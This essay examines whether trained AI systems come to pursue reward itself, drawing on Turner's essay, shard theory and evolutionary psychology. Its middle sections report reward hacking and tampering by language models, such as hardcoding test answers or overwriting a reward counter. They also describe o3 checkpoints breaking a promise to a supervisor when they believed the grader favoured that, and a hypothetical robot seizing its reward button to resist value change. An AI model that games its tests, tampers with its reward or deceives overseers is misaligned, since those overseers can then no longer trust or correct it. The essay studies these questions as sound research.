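Reward can strengthen a way of thinking only if the learner already thinks that way at least occasionally. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". If the robot later learns that the button exists and what it does, its decisions will already depend on trash.

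Turner compares asking why the robot would not think "putting trash away leads to reward" from the beginning to asking why, in a blue room, it would not think "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue". Both thoughts would fit the robot's experience, and there is no special reason for a network that starts from random parameters to form either.

A pretrained language model, however, has already read about reward, reinforcement learning and AI systems that cheat by the time it receives its first reward. In December 2025 Turner withdrew the 2022 argument, writing that it had not accounted for this. A model can have thoughts about reward from the start, and by Turner's reasoning reward can then strengthen them. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022. Another reason is that a model might have learned from its reading that clever AIs chase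 reward, and then play that part. Turner has also come to think that developers who wanted a language model to prioritize reward could quite easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

Training could strengthen even rare thoughts about reward if they help with many different tasks. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at any task involve reasoning about what the grader will reward, 30% of its attempts at each task use a trick specific to that task, and both approaches always succeed. If the model attempts each of 10 tasks once, training will strengthen the reasoning about reward 0.1 times on average and each trick 0.3 times. With 100 tasks, the averages are 1 and 0.3.

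*Physics of RL* (2026) studies this effect in a mathematical toy model. Enough diversity in the training tasks makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, however low its starting probability. The boundary between the runs where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line when diversity and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. Real networks may not share as much between tasks as the toy model does, but Turner's essay had already suggested that a broad curriculum could reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, while reinforcing each specialized skill only in its own setting.

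The effect also directly threatens plural values, because varied tasks could favour the one drive that is useful for all of them instead of giving an agent many separate drives.

### Buttons that the learner never presses

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that if cocaine on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, a person whose learning met the theorems' conditions would end up travelling there to take it. People can avoid this because they don't try everything, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

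What reward reinforces depends heavily on what the learner tries. Suppose the trash robot chooses among three options and updates its score for each using REINFORCE with a step size of 1. It presses its own reward button with probability 0.001, which earns 10, and picks up trash with probability 0.5, which earns 1. The third option, doing anything else, earns 0. The average reward is 0.001 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51. The expected change in each option's score is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average.

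| Option | Probability | Reward | Expected first push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 × 9.49 ≈ 0.0095 |
| Pick up trash | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 |
| Anything else | 0.499 | 0 | 0.499 × (−0.51) ≈ −0.254 |

At first, the push towards picking up trash is about 26 times as strong as the push towards pressing the button, although the button gives ten times the reward. An ideal learner, which follows the expected push exactly and never stops learning, will still end up pressing the button. Suppose it picks up trash 99% of the time and presses the button 0.1% of the time. Its average reward is then 1, the same as the reward for trash, so picking up trash gets no further push, while the reward for pressing the button is still 9 above average.

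Training updates a real learner using the rewards it actually receives. If the probability of pressing the button stays at 0.001, a robot with 100 tries has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, of ever pressing it. Otherwise, the robot never receives the button's reward, so that reward can't reinforce pressing. But if the robot does press once, a single update with this step size raises the probability of pressing from 0.001 to more than 0.999. Practical algorithms limit the size of each update, but the example shows why Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee how pressing would change it.

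Exploration therefore protects the learner only when the button is rare relative to the amount of training. With 10,000 tries instead of 100, the robot is almost certain to press it. Large training runs involve far more than 10,000 attempts, so the button would have to be much harder to find. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes the underlying pattern as "rich-get-richer", meaning that what a model finally learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first. Developers can also change the starting odds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model before reinforcement learning, using data in which one chosen quotation made up a fifth of the examples. This let them study a behaviour that would otherwise have been extremely rare.

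Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when the button is easy to find. In a small grid world, agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for finishing and for reducing three artificial needs that grew over time (to explore, to grasp things and to open doors). In some runs, one of the agent's seven actions was a button that reset all three needs to zero. An agent acting at random would press it about once every seven steps.

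Agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button available and in 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the first task in every run.

The agents were poor at getting reward, so their behavior doesn't prove that reward had become their goal. The needs started at a level worth 0.75 in total. Since the agent lost reward as they grew, pressing repeatedly only won back that loss, and an agent that never finished the task could not earn more than 0.75. On all 200 layouts Metoyer sampled, an agent could earn more by finishing. The best plan Metoyer found was to press once or twice and also finish, but the trained agents chose among their actions almost at random. The button had disrupted their learning without making them good at getting reward. The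 experiment therefore supports both Turner's advice about keeping buttons away from early learners and the claim that learners don't simply converge on the highest reward.

### Why an agent might refuse the button

Suppose the robot has come to value having trash put away and can predict the effects of its own training. It predicts that pressing the button would bring reward, that the reward would make it more likely to press again, and that it would soon be pressing buttons instead of putting trash away. That outcome is bad by its present values, so it doesn't press the button. Turner compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they care about other things and expect that the drug would change them. The same reasoning applies to almost any value the agent might already have.

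This works only if the agent already values something other than reward, understands how training would change it, and has enough control over its own behaviour. A policy that picks its actions partly at random may occasionally press the button even if it has reasoned against doing so. Learners that lack foresight, like the ones in Metoyer's grid world, get no protection.

The human comparison also provides evidence against the argument. Some people do become addicted, and Turner counts people who strongly value reward as the best remaining evidence that a reinforcement learner can do so. Turner also guesses, in a footnote, that most people about to eat pizza would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Turner notes that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal, but preferring the pleasure to the pizza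 has the same form as the preference that defines a reward optimizer.

An agent that wants to keep its values may also have reason to seek reward. Suppose an agent likes raspberries and learns that its trainers will reward it for collecting blueberries. It could avoid blueberries so that reward never makes it like them, or collect them so that it scores well and training leaves its values unchanged. Byrnes thinks the better strategy depends on the algorithm. The agent should avoid blueberries if rewards strengthen particular habits as it acts, but collect them if each update favours whole policies that scored well, roughly as evolution favours whole organisms. The agent that collects blueberries pursues reward only as a means and still has raspberries as its final value. Pope made a related point about the trash robot, which might take control of the button just to stop anyone from using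 it to change the robot's values.

### Reward optimization and specification gaming

Language models often cheat on tests. A model asked to write a function may write one that only recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers usually call this "reward hacking", and many people have taken it as proof that reward is the model's goal. Turner answers that the term covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, the AI scores well by an unintended route, such as hardcoding the answers. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it.

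Three hypothetical coding agents each have a single goal. In the first situation, the agent's reward depends on tests that it can easily cheat. In the second, it can instead overwrite the reward counter, but doing so leaves no time to write code.

| What the agent wants | Tests that are easy to cheat | A reward counter it can overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Writes the function | Writes the function |
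| Passed tests | Hardcodes the answers | Hardcodes the answers |
| Reward | Hardcodes the answers | Overwrites the counter |

Hardcoding rules out the first agent but doesn't distinguish between the other two. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's findings about models that cheat, Turner (posting as TurnTrout) argued that the models optimize for things like passing the tests. OpenAI had compared them to people who cheat for money, but those people already wanted money, whereas reward simply updates the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly excludes hardcoded answers from its category of AIs that aim to be reinforced, selected or deployed.

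Some cases are hard to classify. One model, told to make a program run faster, changed the timer so that it always showed zero seconds. This is specification gaming if the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function. Some researchers also doubt that the distinction matters much in practice, since a model that will do anything to pass the tests can be dangerous even if reward is not its goal. But the distinction matters a great deal for determining how many values an agent has, because a model whose goal is to pass tests when it codes could have other goals elsewhere, while a pure reward optimizer has the same goal everywhere.

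Tampering with the reward is better evidence of reward optimization than hardcoding is. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), a language model that could rewrite its own reward did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%. Turner, who gives a count of 8, takes the rarity of tampering as support for the 2022 essay. The rarity is evidence against a model that reliably tampers whenever it can. But a reward optimizer might leave the reward unaltered and choose whichever ordinary action earns the most, and a count of tampering would not detect that.

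Researchers cannot settle whether a model wants reward for its own sake by reading its written reasoning. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees four possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from texts about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking reward for its own sake. Only the last explanation would contradict the essay.

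### Two predictions

In December 2025 Turner set out two predictions that could prove the view wrong. The first is that nobody will publish a convincing demonstration of a system that becomes a reward optimizer through ordinary reinforcement learning. To count against it, a result would have to meet three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied contexts.
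- This comes from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it, and does not merely find unintended ways to complete tasks.

The second prediction is about the cause of the behaviour. It fails only if the first one fails and good evidence also shows that the behaviour did not come from stereotypes about misbehaving AI. Such evidence could be a replication in a model trained on no text about AI, a demonstration that the behaviour persists after those stereotypes are removed, or an analysis that traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

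Two studies from 2026 are relevant to the first prediction, but neither meets its conditions. The agents in Metoyer's study pressed a button that changed their own reward, but they behaved almost randomly and did not reliably choose reward over the task.

The other study is stronger evidence that models come to care what graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They gave the models false beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. Some copies were taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others were taught the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Late in the run,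 copies that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies that believed it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late model's behaviour thus depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward only strengthens habits unrelated to reward. But a model that broke its promise also completed its task, so it never had to choose between the two, and the experiment gave it no way to tamper with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that pleases the grader for some other end, such as avoiding modification. They add that a model may seek reward only in some contexts. For instance, it may reason about graders when it codes but rely on a sense of what users like when it chats.

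Neither study therefore refutes Turner's predictions, although the result of 87% against 9% makes the first prediction look less safe than it did in December 2025. If someone trains a reward optimizer, that will not show that reinforcement learners aim at reward by definition. The second step of the case for plural values will fail for that system, though, unless the system also has other goals.

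### A goal other than reward can still be a single goal

Suppose all four premises hold for the trash robot: its updates strengthened the handling of trash, selection gave no advantage to wanting reward, the robot learned about the button late, and it now refuses to press the button. The robot is then not a reward optimizer, but it may still want only for trash to be put away, in which case it has one final value.

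*Reward is not the optimization target* allows for an agent with a single value. It predicts that before an agent optimizes reward, it will come to optimize "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward", and one aspect is enough to satisfy that prediction. The premise about selection doesn't rule out a single value either, because an agent that wants only to touch red things scores as well as one that also wants to reach goals. The premise about refusing the button applies equally to agents with one value and agents with ten, since either would lose what it cares about by pressing it.

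Turner's argument rules out reward as the agent's single goal, but the agent could still have a different single goal. An argument for plural values also has to explain why credit assignment would build separate drives in the same network when a single drive, such as finishing whatever task is at hand, might earn the same rewards.

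## How separate, context-bound values could form

Pope and Turner published shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people acquire their values, and they expect neural networks trained on reward to acquire values in much the same way. They think that because rewards arrive in many kinds of situation, many drives develop, each strongest in situations like the ones where it formed.

### Three assumptions about the brain

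Pope and Turner first assume that most of the brain's circuits start out close to random. Genes lay out the regions and wire up some simple behaviours, such as the heartbeat and pulling a hand back from a hot stove. They don't supply a circuit that recognises dogs or thoughts of death. Each brain learns such concepts and stores them in places that can't be predicted from its genes, so Pope and Turner think genes can't wire a fear directly to the concept of death.

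The second assumption is that the brain constantly trains itself to predict what its senses will register. Some of these predictions are about the next second, and others are about whether the person will soon be ill. In the process, the brain builds a world model, an internal picture of where things are and what leads to what.

The third is that the brain learns by reinforcement, with simple inborn circuits that respond to things like sugar on the tongue. Whatever reliably precedes a reward can also become rewarding. If a trainer makes the same sound before every treat, the dog eventually finds the sound rewarding in itself.

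One experiment that Pope described on AXRP doesn't fully fit the third assumption. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer. Their only experiences with it had been bad, so past reward could not have built this drive. Pope, following Byrnes, thinks that rats have an inborn predictor of salty tastes, which learns during life which objects go with salt, and an inborn rule that makes those objects attractive when the body needs salt. The drive depends on context, as shard theory expects, but the rats inherited that dependence.

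### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to want juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random and happens to get some juice into its mouth. The sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens whatever was active in the brain just before.

A baby's reward circuit has no way to isolate the activity that led to a reward. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests it might use a crude rule and strengthen everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, except what was already running before that. This also strengthens many pointless twitches, but they come before failures as often as before successes, so they gain little in the long run. Grabbing a pouch in the middle of the visual field and drinking from it keeps leading to sugar, so this behavior becomes stronger, though at this stage it is only a reflex.

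Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings. Suppose the baby happens to turn around when its world model represents the juice as behind it. It sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. The reward now strengthens both the grabbing and the turning around when the baby thinks the juice is behind it. The baby's actions now depend on where it thinks the juice is, even when the juice is out of sight.

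Later the baby can predict the results of its movements. A rule such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make the movement" leads to more juice, so reward strengthens that rule too. Several such rules in a row form a simple plan, such as crawling to the kitchen. Pope and Turner call the whole collection of reflexes, searches and plans a juice shard.

At every stage, reward strengthened activity about juice (what it looks like, where it is, how to reach it) rather than about the reward circuit. Like the trash robot with its button, the child will already want something else by the time it learns that the circuit exists.

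The story doesn't show whether the child wants juice for its own sake. Every rewarded sip also tasted sweet, so the child may have learned to value the taste, and juice only as a means to it. Taking the sugar out wouldn't settle the question, because a child who then stopped drinking the juice might still have wanted it for its own sake at first. Without sugar the reward stops, and further learning can weaken any drive the reward had built. A fair test needs a learner that knows about the change before its first sugarless sip, or one whose learning has stopped. Researchers can stop a neural network's learning, which makes networks better test subjects than babies.

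### How shards bid for plans

A baby may have separate shards for juice, company and toys, all competing to influence what one body does. Pope and Turner describe this competition as bidding. An active shard influences the baby's planning, rather than moving the muscles directly, in whatever ways have led to the relevant reward before, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind. Pope and Turner guess that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does.

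Suppose a baby can see a juice pouch to its left and a friendly adult to its right. The juice shard adds 3 points to any plan that leads to juice, and the company shard adds 2 points to any plan that leads to the adult.

| Plan | Juice bid | Company bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl to the juice | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep turning from one to the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
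| Fetch the juice and take it to the adult | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The baby chooses the last plan. Constant dithering brings no reward, so the baby should learn to avoid it. If the juice is out of sight and the baby isn't thinking about it, the juice shard doesn't affect the choice, and the baby crawls to the adult.

The numbers and the addition are only an illustration. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who broke shard theory down into nine theses in December 2022, observed that the theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action.

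Bidding can explain some familiar behaviour. On AXRP, Pope discussed people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. Someone who valued Oreos and fitness at fixed rates would have no reason to do this, since they could keep the Oreos at home and not eat them. But suppose the drive towards fitness always bids 5, while the drive towards Oreos bids 2 when they are only a thought and 8 when they are on the table. When planning the week's shopping, the person can foresee that the drive towards Oreos would win at home, and decide not to buy any. Udell gives a similar account of drinkers who alternate between carefully avoiding bars and drinking heavily once they are inside one.

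### Helping the child in the pond

Pope and Turner apply the theory to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. They argue that people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, for example when the child smiled at them. The resulting drive is therefore strong when a child is in view and weak when someone reads about one.

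They explain obedience in the same way. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. About 65% gave the highest shock when the victim was in another room, 40% when the victim was in the same room, and 30% when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When the victim was in another room and the experimenter gave orders by telephone, only about 20% did.

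Shard theory implies that two drives competed in participants in Milgram's obedience experiments. One grew from years of obeying parents and teachers, and an authority in the room activates it. The other grew from helping people, and a suffering person nearby activates it. Moving either person away should weaken the matching drive. Consistent with this, participants obeyed less when the experimenter gave orders by phone, and more when the person apparently receiving the shocks was in another room.

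The theory fits these results well, but Pope and Turner already knew the results and could not have calculated 65% or 20% from the theory. A person with a single value could also behave this way. Someone who only wanted to avoid disapproval would feel the experimenter's disapproval more strongly when they were in the same room, and the same is true of the victim's. Like the trader who buys different goods in different towns, this person would act differently in different situations while always wanting the same thing.

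### Inherited differences in values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that Pope and Turner give genes too small a role. His evidence is about heritability, the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences. A 2015 review that combined studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits, while growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Political values are about 40% heritable, and religious and moral attitudes are also partly heritable.

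Miller adds that genetic influence should fade with age if genes only set up a few crude reward circuits before experience takes over. Genetic influence on intelligence instead rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Some heritable values, such as preferences in a partner, don't appear until puberty.

Pope replied that he had expected heritability of about half. Genes can shape values by shaping the reward circuits, whose effects can build up over a lifetime. Someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably learn to love sweets. On AXRP, Pope admitted that religiosity was harder to explain and suggested that some people's circuits may respond more strongly to awe. Turner pointed out that skill at mathematics is heritable too, although evolution can hardly have wired mathematics into the brain.

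Heritability figures don't distinguish inborn values from inborn rewards, since either would make relatives alike. In *Heritability*, Byrnes similarly warns against expecting such studies to lead directly to an account of the mechanism. Miller's findings are therefore stronger evidence against a blank-slate view of the mind than against shard theory, which Pope says was never meant to be a blank-slate theory.

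But if people differ in their love of sweets, company and awe because their reward circuits differ, then evolution supplied part of the variety in human values through the rewards. The more shard theorists rely on these differences to answer Miller, the weaker the human evidence that learning can create variety by itself.

### Values that come from thinking

Another objection, from psychology and neuroscience, is that conditioning is only one of the ways people learn. In the juice story, rewards attach to things and actions, but people also learn by imitating others, being told things and reasoning. A person may reach for a juice box, remember that it belongs to a colleague and stop. People probably get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from others, and they can use those ideas to override a conditioned urge or combine separate experiences into one outlook.

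Filan said on the AXRP podcast that, as a vegan, he passes over meat on a menu although he doesn't find it unappetising. Pope replied that a situation can include what someone is thinking about, so some shards become active mainly during reflection. He suggested that people learn to like symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend concern from humans to animals. He also thinks that parts of the brain learn to assess thoughts and reward them directly, whatever the person does.

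This answers the objection that shard theory cannot account for reflection. But if any thought can be a context and the brain can learn to reward any thought, it is hard to name a value the theory rules out. These learned inner rewards also make the human case less like training on a single number.

### Whether it is new, and whether it is a theory

Critics have also complained that the ideas in shard theory are old. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a society of simple parts in the 1980s, and Kaj Sotala had already written about parts of the mind that learn by reinforcement and compete for control. Neuroscientists describe the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in a similar way. Separate regions specialise in tracking prey, fleeing or building a nest, and each sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances. Another structure lets the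 strongest signal through to the muscles.

The lamprey, which one reader took as support for Pope and Turner, supports only part of their account. Its brain chooses between competing behaviours, but evolution may well have supplied those behaviours, whereas Pope and Turner's account requires learning to create them.

Shard theory's imprecision is a more serious problem. Chan found no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, complained that the theory was not even a hypothesis, since it mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. He thought its supporters were neglecting the most interesting question, which is how such rules combine into an agent that pursues goals rationally. Turner replied that the theory is about rules that interlock and gradually build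 up intelligence, but he conceded a substantial gap in the middle of the explanation. He then turned to experiments and counted one, on a maze-solving network, as a first confirmation.

Shard theory has proved hard to formalize. MATS's *Team Shard*, which describes a research group at a training programme for alignment researchers, still invites applicants to help with this. One proposal is to record how each round of reinforcement changes a network's parameters and call each recurring pattern of change a shard. Researchers could then count shards, but they would still have to find out whether a pattern corresponds to something the agent wants.

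### Strong and weak claims

Shard theory is a set of claims, so a person can accept some and reject others. Chan's nine theses make this easier because several have a modest version that Chan accepts and a bolder one that Chan doubts.

| Subject | Modest version | Bolder version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A trained agent need not end up pursuing reward | It is usually a mistake to think of a trained agent as maximizing reward |
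| Order of experience | Early experiences can affect an agent's final values | They matter a great deal under nearly all current methods, while the design of the network matters little |
| Control | Some schedule of rewards would produce the values a designer wants | Designers can work out that schedule and rely on it |

The case for plural values requires only the modest claim about reward and Chan's first thesis, that an agent is made up of context-bound influences on its decisions. It doesn't require the bolder claims about order and control, which even shard theorists disagree about. Chan lists strong dependence on the order of experience as part of the theory, but Pope, in a note added to the AXRP interview, said that deep learning is not that sensitive. He cited a study in which different kinds of image classifier learned to recognise images in much the same order. Chan, by contrast,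 cites small networks that settled on different internal methods when trained on the same arithmetic task from different random starts.

Chan's doubt about the bolder claim on reward is more relevant to plurality. Chan argues that there is a reason to expect varied training to favour the pursuit of reward itself, because fewer other things accompany reward in every task. Chan compares viewing agents as reward maximizers to Newton's physics, which is wrong in some important cases but a good first approximation.

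A further thesis is that shards are mostly about things in the world, which would give an agent something other than reward to care about. But another thesis is that goal-directed shards eventually take control of the agent, which could leave it with fewer values than it started with.

### From "not reward" to "many values"

To get from an agent that doesn't pursue reward to an agent with several values, shard theory needs three premises:

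1. Credit goes to whatever was active when the reward arrived.
2. Rewarded situations differ, so different thoughts and actions are active in them.
3. Nothing forces the resulting drives to merge or lets one of them crowd out the rest.

The first premise is about the learning algorithm and holds whatever the reward measures. The second applies differently to humans than to agents trained on a single measure. The third depends on what happens as the agent becomes more capable.

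Pope and Turner write that many shards grow in a baby because the human reward system offers "a range of feedback signals". Sugar and smiles both set off rewards. If the circuits behind these rewards all feed into one number, that number tracks many things, as a developer's weighted sum of test results and human approval does. If they feed into separate channels, the brain has more than one signal. Either way, people are not agents trained on a reward that tracks one thing.

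Suppose a baby is rewarded in 100 episodes. In 50 it has juice and is thinking about juice, and in the other 50 it is with a smiling parent and is thinking about the parent. The obvious thing all 100 episodes have in common is the reward, which the baby can't think about, so one would expect two separate drives to form, one for juice and one for the parent.

Suppose the agent rewarded only for round pebbles has collected 100 of them, 50 by boat along a rocky coast and 50 with helpers in a bay.

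| What was active | Baby: juice and smiles | Pebble collector |
|---|---|---|
| Computations specific to the first kind of episode | 50 (juice) | 50 (boats) |
| Computations specific to the second kind | 50 (parent) | 50 (helpers) |
| Computations about a goal common to both | 0 | 100 (pebbles) |

The pebble collector also faces different situations, so the second premise is true of it. But these situations involve different means to the same end, so a drive towards that end gets credit every time. What the agent learns about boats and helpers may simply serve that drive. The premises that lead us to expect two values in the baby are therefore compatible with a single value in the pebble collector.

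The collector could still end up with several drives, because it may have no concept of a pebble when they form. Udell points out that a shard can respond only to things the network can already detect. An early network might detect pale lumps on sand and dark lumps under water, but have no single feature that covers both. No computation would then earn credit in all 100 episodes, and two drives would form where the designer intended one. On a beach covered with white shells, the agent might gather them. If it kept gathering them after learning what a pebble was and that shells earn nothing, it would value shells for their own sake.

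Training on one measure can teach a model to use a stand-in even when it already has a better concept. On AXRP, Pope described language models that could already represent whether one sentence implies another. When researchers trained them further to make that judgment, some learned to check how many words the two sentences had in common. Those models made no mistakes on the training examples but failed on others. Pope takes this as a sign that networks keep many overlapping concepts available at once. The example is better evidence for stand-ins than for several drives side by side, because a model that has swapped one criterion for another still has only one.

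### An AI that makes diamonds

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once posed the challenge of designing an AI that would reliably make as much diamond as possible. They chose diamond because it is easy to define, so the hard part would be giving an AI any chosen goal at all. Turner used shard theory to sketch a solution in which developers make sure the AI has a concept of diamond, then reward it in varied situations involving diamonds. Nate Soares, a researcher at the institute, thought this would fail.

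Soares first objected that training only on diamonds would produce a simple robot that moves towards diamonds. To make the AI intelligent, developers would need tasks that require thought, and rewards on those tasks would also strengthen drives towards understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the AI's interest in diamonds would probably split into separate drives towards glittering things, stones cut in certain ways and being near diamonds.

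Soares and Turner both expect a reward for diamonds to leave an AI with more than one drive. Soares, a critic of shard theory, meant this prediction as a criticism, since the designer wanted one goal. The two disagree about whether developers could make the drive towards diamonds strong and accurate enough to matter. Udell is more hopeful about partial success, and argues that an AI with only a few human-like drives among many strange ones would still give some weight to what people care about.

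Soares's other objection, to the third premise, is that an intelligent AI will eventually notice that its drives conflict, and nobody knows how it will resolve the conflict. Soares points out that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who reflects on this might decide to care about distant people as much as those nearby, or to care less about those nearby. The strongest feeling does not always determine the outcome. A person who greatly enjoys mocking opponents but feels faintly uneasy about it may, on reflection, endorse the unease. An AI that began with a dozen drives, one of them for diamonds, could go through the same process and end up with fewer, possibly without the one for diamonds.

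## Why selection for one measure produced creatures with many motives

People have many motives, although natural selection favours genes by a single measure, how well they spread. By that measure, friendship, music and food matter only as far as they help people reproduce. Yet people sing without thinking about their descendants, and many enjoy sex while avoiding pregnancy.

### What natural selection measures

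The measure is inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. An animal can spread its genes by having offspring, or by helping relatives, who share many of its genes, to have more. As *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* explains, Hamilton started with the number of offspring an individual would raise without any social interactions. He then added the individual's effects on everyone's offspring, including its own, weighted by relatedness:

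inclusive fitness = baseline offspring + sum of (relatedness × change in offspring that the individual causes)

Relatedness is 1 to oneself, 0 to a random member of the population and normally 0.5 to a full sibling. Suppose a bird would raise two chicks on its own. It spends part of the season feeding its full sister's brood instead, so it raises one chick fewer and its sister raises three more. Its inclusive fitness is 2 − 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, which is higher than the 2 it would have had without helping. If it had helped a random member of the population, its inclusive fitness would have been 1. The sister's own inclusive fitness doesn't include the three extra chicks, because she didn't cause them.

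Hamilton treated inclusive fitness as a property of an individual, but according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, others apply the term to a trait, a strategy or a lineage. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, deny that individuals have a fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they point out that different genes in one body can spread in different ways. Mitochondria, for example, normally pass only from mothers to their children, so a mutation in them that helps daughters can spread even if it harms sons. "One measure" is therefore a slight simplification. But for any gene, the measure is how well it spreads, and human motives are very different from that measure.

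### Carrying out adaptations and aiming at fitness

An adaptation is a feature that became common because it helped earlier generations spread the genes behind it. Tooby and Cosmides think people often confuse the process that built an adaptation with the way it works. Selection resembles the pursuit of a goal because designs that spread more genes become more common, and some mental mechanisms do pursue goals. People who confuse the two can mistakenly conclude that organisms strive for fitness.

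Even careful definitions can encourage this. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* describes relatedness as the value an individual places on others' offspring. Tooby and Cosmides don't object to such metaphors as aids to thought, as long as nobody mistakes them for facts about what the animal wants.

They were arguing with biologists who explained present behaviour by its present contribution to fitness. Robin Dunbar, for instance, suggested in 1988 that a species' varied social habits might all come from applying one rule, such as raising as many offspring to maturity as possible, in different conditions. Such an animal would be like the trader who deals in both bread and books for profit, except that its single aim would be offspring.

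Tooby and Cosmides's main example against this view comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults they showed little sexual interest in each other. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to an inherited mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spent their first years in close contact. For most of human history such people were usually siblings, whose children would have had a higher risk of genetic disorders. In the kibbutz the same mechanism put people off suitable partners. They knew they weren't related, and anyone aiming to spread their genes could have taken that into account.

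A defender of Dunbar's kind of explanation could suggest a hidden benefit, such as that strangers might make better partners because they are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides reply that one can always construct such a story by adding more circumstances. If a method can make any behaviour look like the pursuit of one thing, as utility functions also can, then fitting the behaviour is not evidence that the creature is really pursuing that thing.

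Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the distinction between executing adaptations and maximising fitness in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Taste buds that respond to sugar and fat became common when calories were scarce. People still enjoy ice cream, which has more of both than anything our ancestors ate, even where calories are plentiful and overeating harms them. Similarly, a screwdriver made for cross-head screws doesn't change shape to fit a slotted one, because the tool has only the shape its designer gave it, not the designer's purpose.

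A creature that "executes adaptations" can still have goals, just as a chess program that only carries out instructions still searches for winning moves. The claim is that none of the programs people inherit searches for ways to increase inclusive fitness.

Contraception is better evidence for this than ice cream, because someone might eat too much ice cream out of ignorance. People who use contraception know that it prevents pregnancy, since that is why they use it, and they keep having sex for decades. So people don't want sex only as a means to reproduction.

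### Why evolution led to many near-term rewards

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why people don't simply want to spread their genes. A creature that wanted only this could work in principle. It wouldn't need a separate drive to eat, because it would eat if it knew that starving would stop it from reproducing. It would explore if it knew that explorers tend to leave more descendants. It would give up fatty food on learning that the food had become harmful, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception.

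A creature that set out to maximise its fitness by reasoning would need to understand inclusive fitness and what promotes it. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently worked out many of the causes of reproductive success. An early human who tried this would have done very badly.

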